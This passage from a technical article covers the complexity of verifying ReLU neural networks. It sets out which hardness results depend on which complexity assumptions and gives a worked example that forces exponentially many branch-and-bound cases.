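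| Statement about ReLU verification | What it assumes | Status of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The violation question is NP-complete | Nothing | – |
| No verifier is fast on every instance | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Some safe instances have no short proof | NP ≠ coNP | Open |
| The exponent of the network size has to grow with the number of inputs | FPT ≠ W[1] | Open |
| That exponent has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs | ETH | False |

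The fourth statement uses the standard assumption of parameterized complexity, the branch of theory that separates the effect of one quantity, such as the number of inputs, from the effect of overall size. Froese and colleagues prove it by translation from the problem of deciding whether a graph contains a clique of a given size. A clique is a group of vertices that are all connected to one another. In the translation, the number of network inputs grows in proportion to the size of the clique.

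That translation could also restore the fifth statement if combined with a replacement hypothesis by Szeider, which Molter describes. The hypothesis is about finding cliques in a square grid of vertices, and the new algorithms do not affect it. If true, it would rule out any method for the clique problem whose exponent grows more slowly than the size of the clique. With the translation, this would again make the exponent grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

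Another substitute, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, is older than ETH. Stearns and Hunt conjectured in 1990 that no algorithm solves logic formulas of length L in time 2 to the power L^(1−ε), for any fixed ε above zero. Brunner and colleagues show that this lower bound carries over to any problem that 3-SAT translates into, but weakens the more the translation lengthens the formula. The network built from a formula grows only in proportion to it, so the bound weakens very little. If the hypothesis holds, no verifier can handle every ReLU network of size s in time 2 to the power s^0.99, though time 2 to the power s/log s could still be enough.

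The refutation changes nothing for verifiers in use. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type give no speedup on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The largest SAT ReLU formula has 100 variables. Turning a trained network into a formula would also take many extra variables for its arithmetic, and these would probably outweigh the slight saving.

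### An exponential proof that needs no assumption

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* contains the common remark that, because verification is NP-hard, the number of cases in branch and bound can grow exponentially. That doesn't quite follow. NP-hardness implies only that the number must outgrow every polynomial on some instances, and only if P and NP differ. For verifiers that bound each ReLU separately, however, a small example proves exponential growth outright. Take the function

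f(s) = max(s + 1, 0) − 2 max(s, 0) + max(s − 1, 0), with s between −2 and 2.

The function f is zero up to s = −1, rises to 1 at s = 0, and falls back to zero from s = 1 onwards. A network can add up k copies of f, each with its own input, and the property to prove is that the sum stays above −0.5. This property holds because f is never negative.

If the verifier hasn't split a copy, the best straight line above max(s, 0) is (s + 2)/2, and the lowest value the bounds allow for f is −1. Other copies can't make up for this, because a split copy never adds a positive amount to the guaranteed minimum. Whatever states the verifier fixes for its three ReLUs, they still allow s = −1 or s = 1, where f is zero. The verifier can therefore close a case only after splitting every copy at least once.

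Setting each input to either −1.5 or 1.5 gives 2ᵏ points. Any two of these differ on at least one copy, and any split on that copy, whether at −1, 0 or 1, puts them in different cases. Each closed case therefore contains at most one of the points, so the proof has at least 2ᵏ leaves. With 20 copies, or 60 ReLUs, that is more than a million.

If the rule is changed to require a sum above zero, the instance becomes violated. From any input between −1 and 1 other than 0, the slope leads outwards to where f is zero, so a gradient attack finds a violation within a few steps. Branch and bound takes a moment on this question, but needs at least a million cases to prove the original rule on the same network.

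Yet the safe instance has a short proof. One split at s = 0 shows that a single copy is never negative, and since the copies don't interact, 20 copies need only 40 cases in total. A verifier that bounds the three ReLUs of each copy jointly needs no split. Other safe instances may have no short proof in any format, but proving this would require proving that NP and coNP differ.
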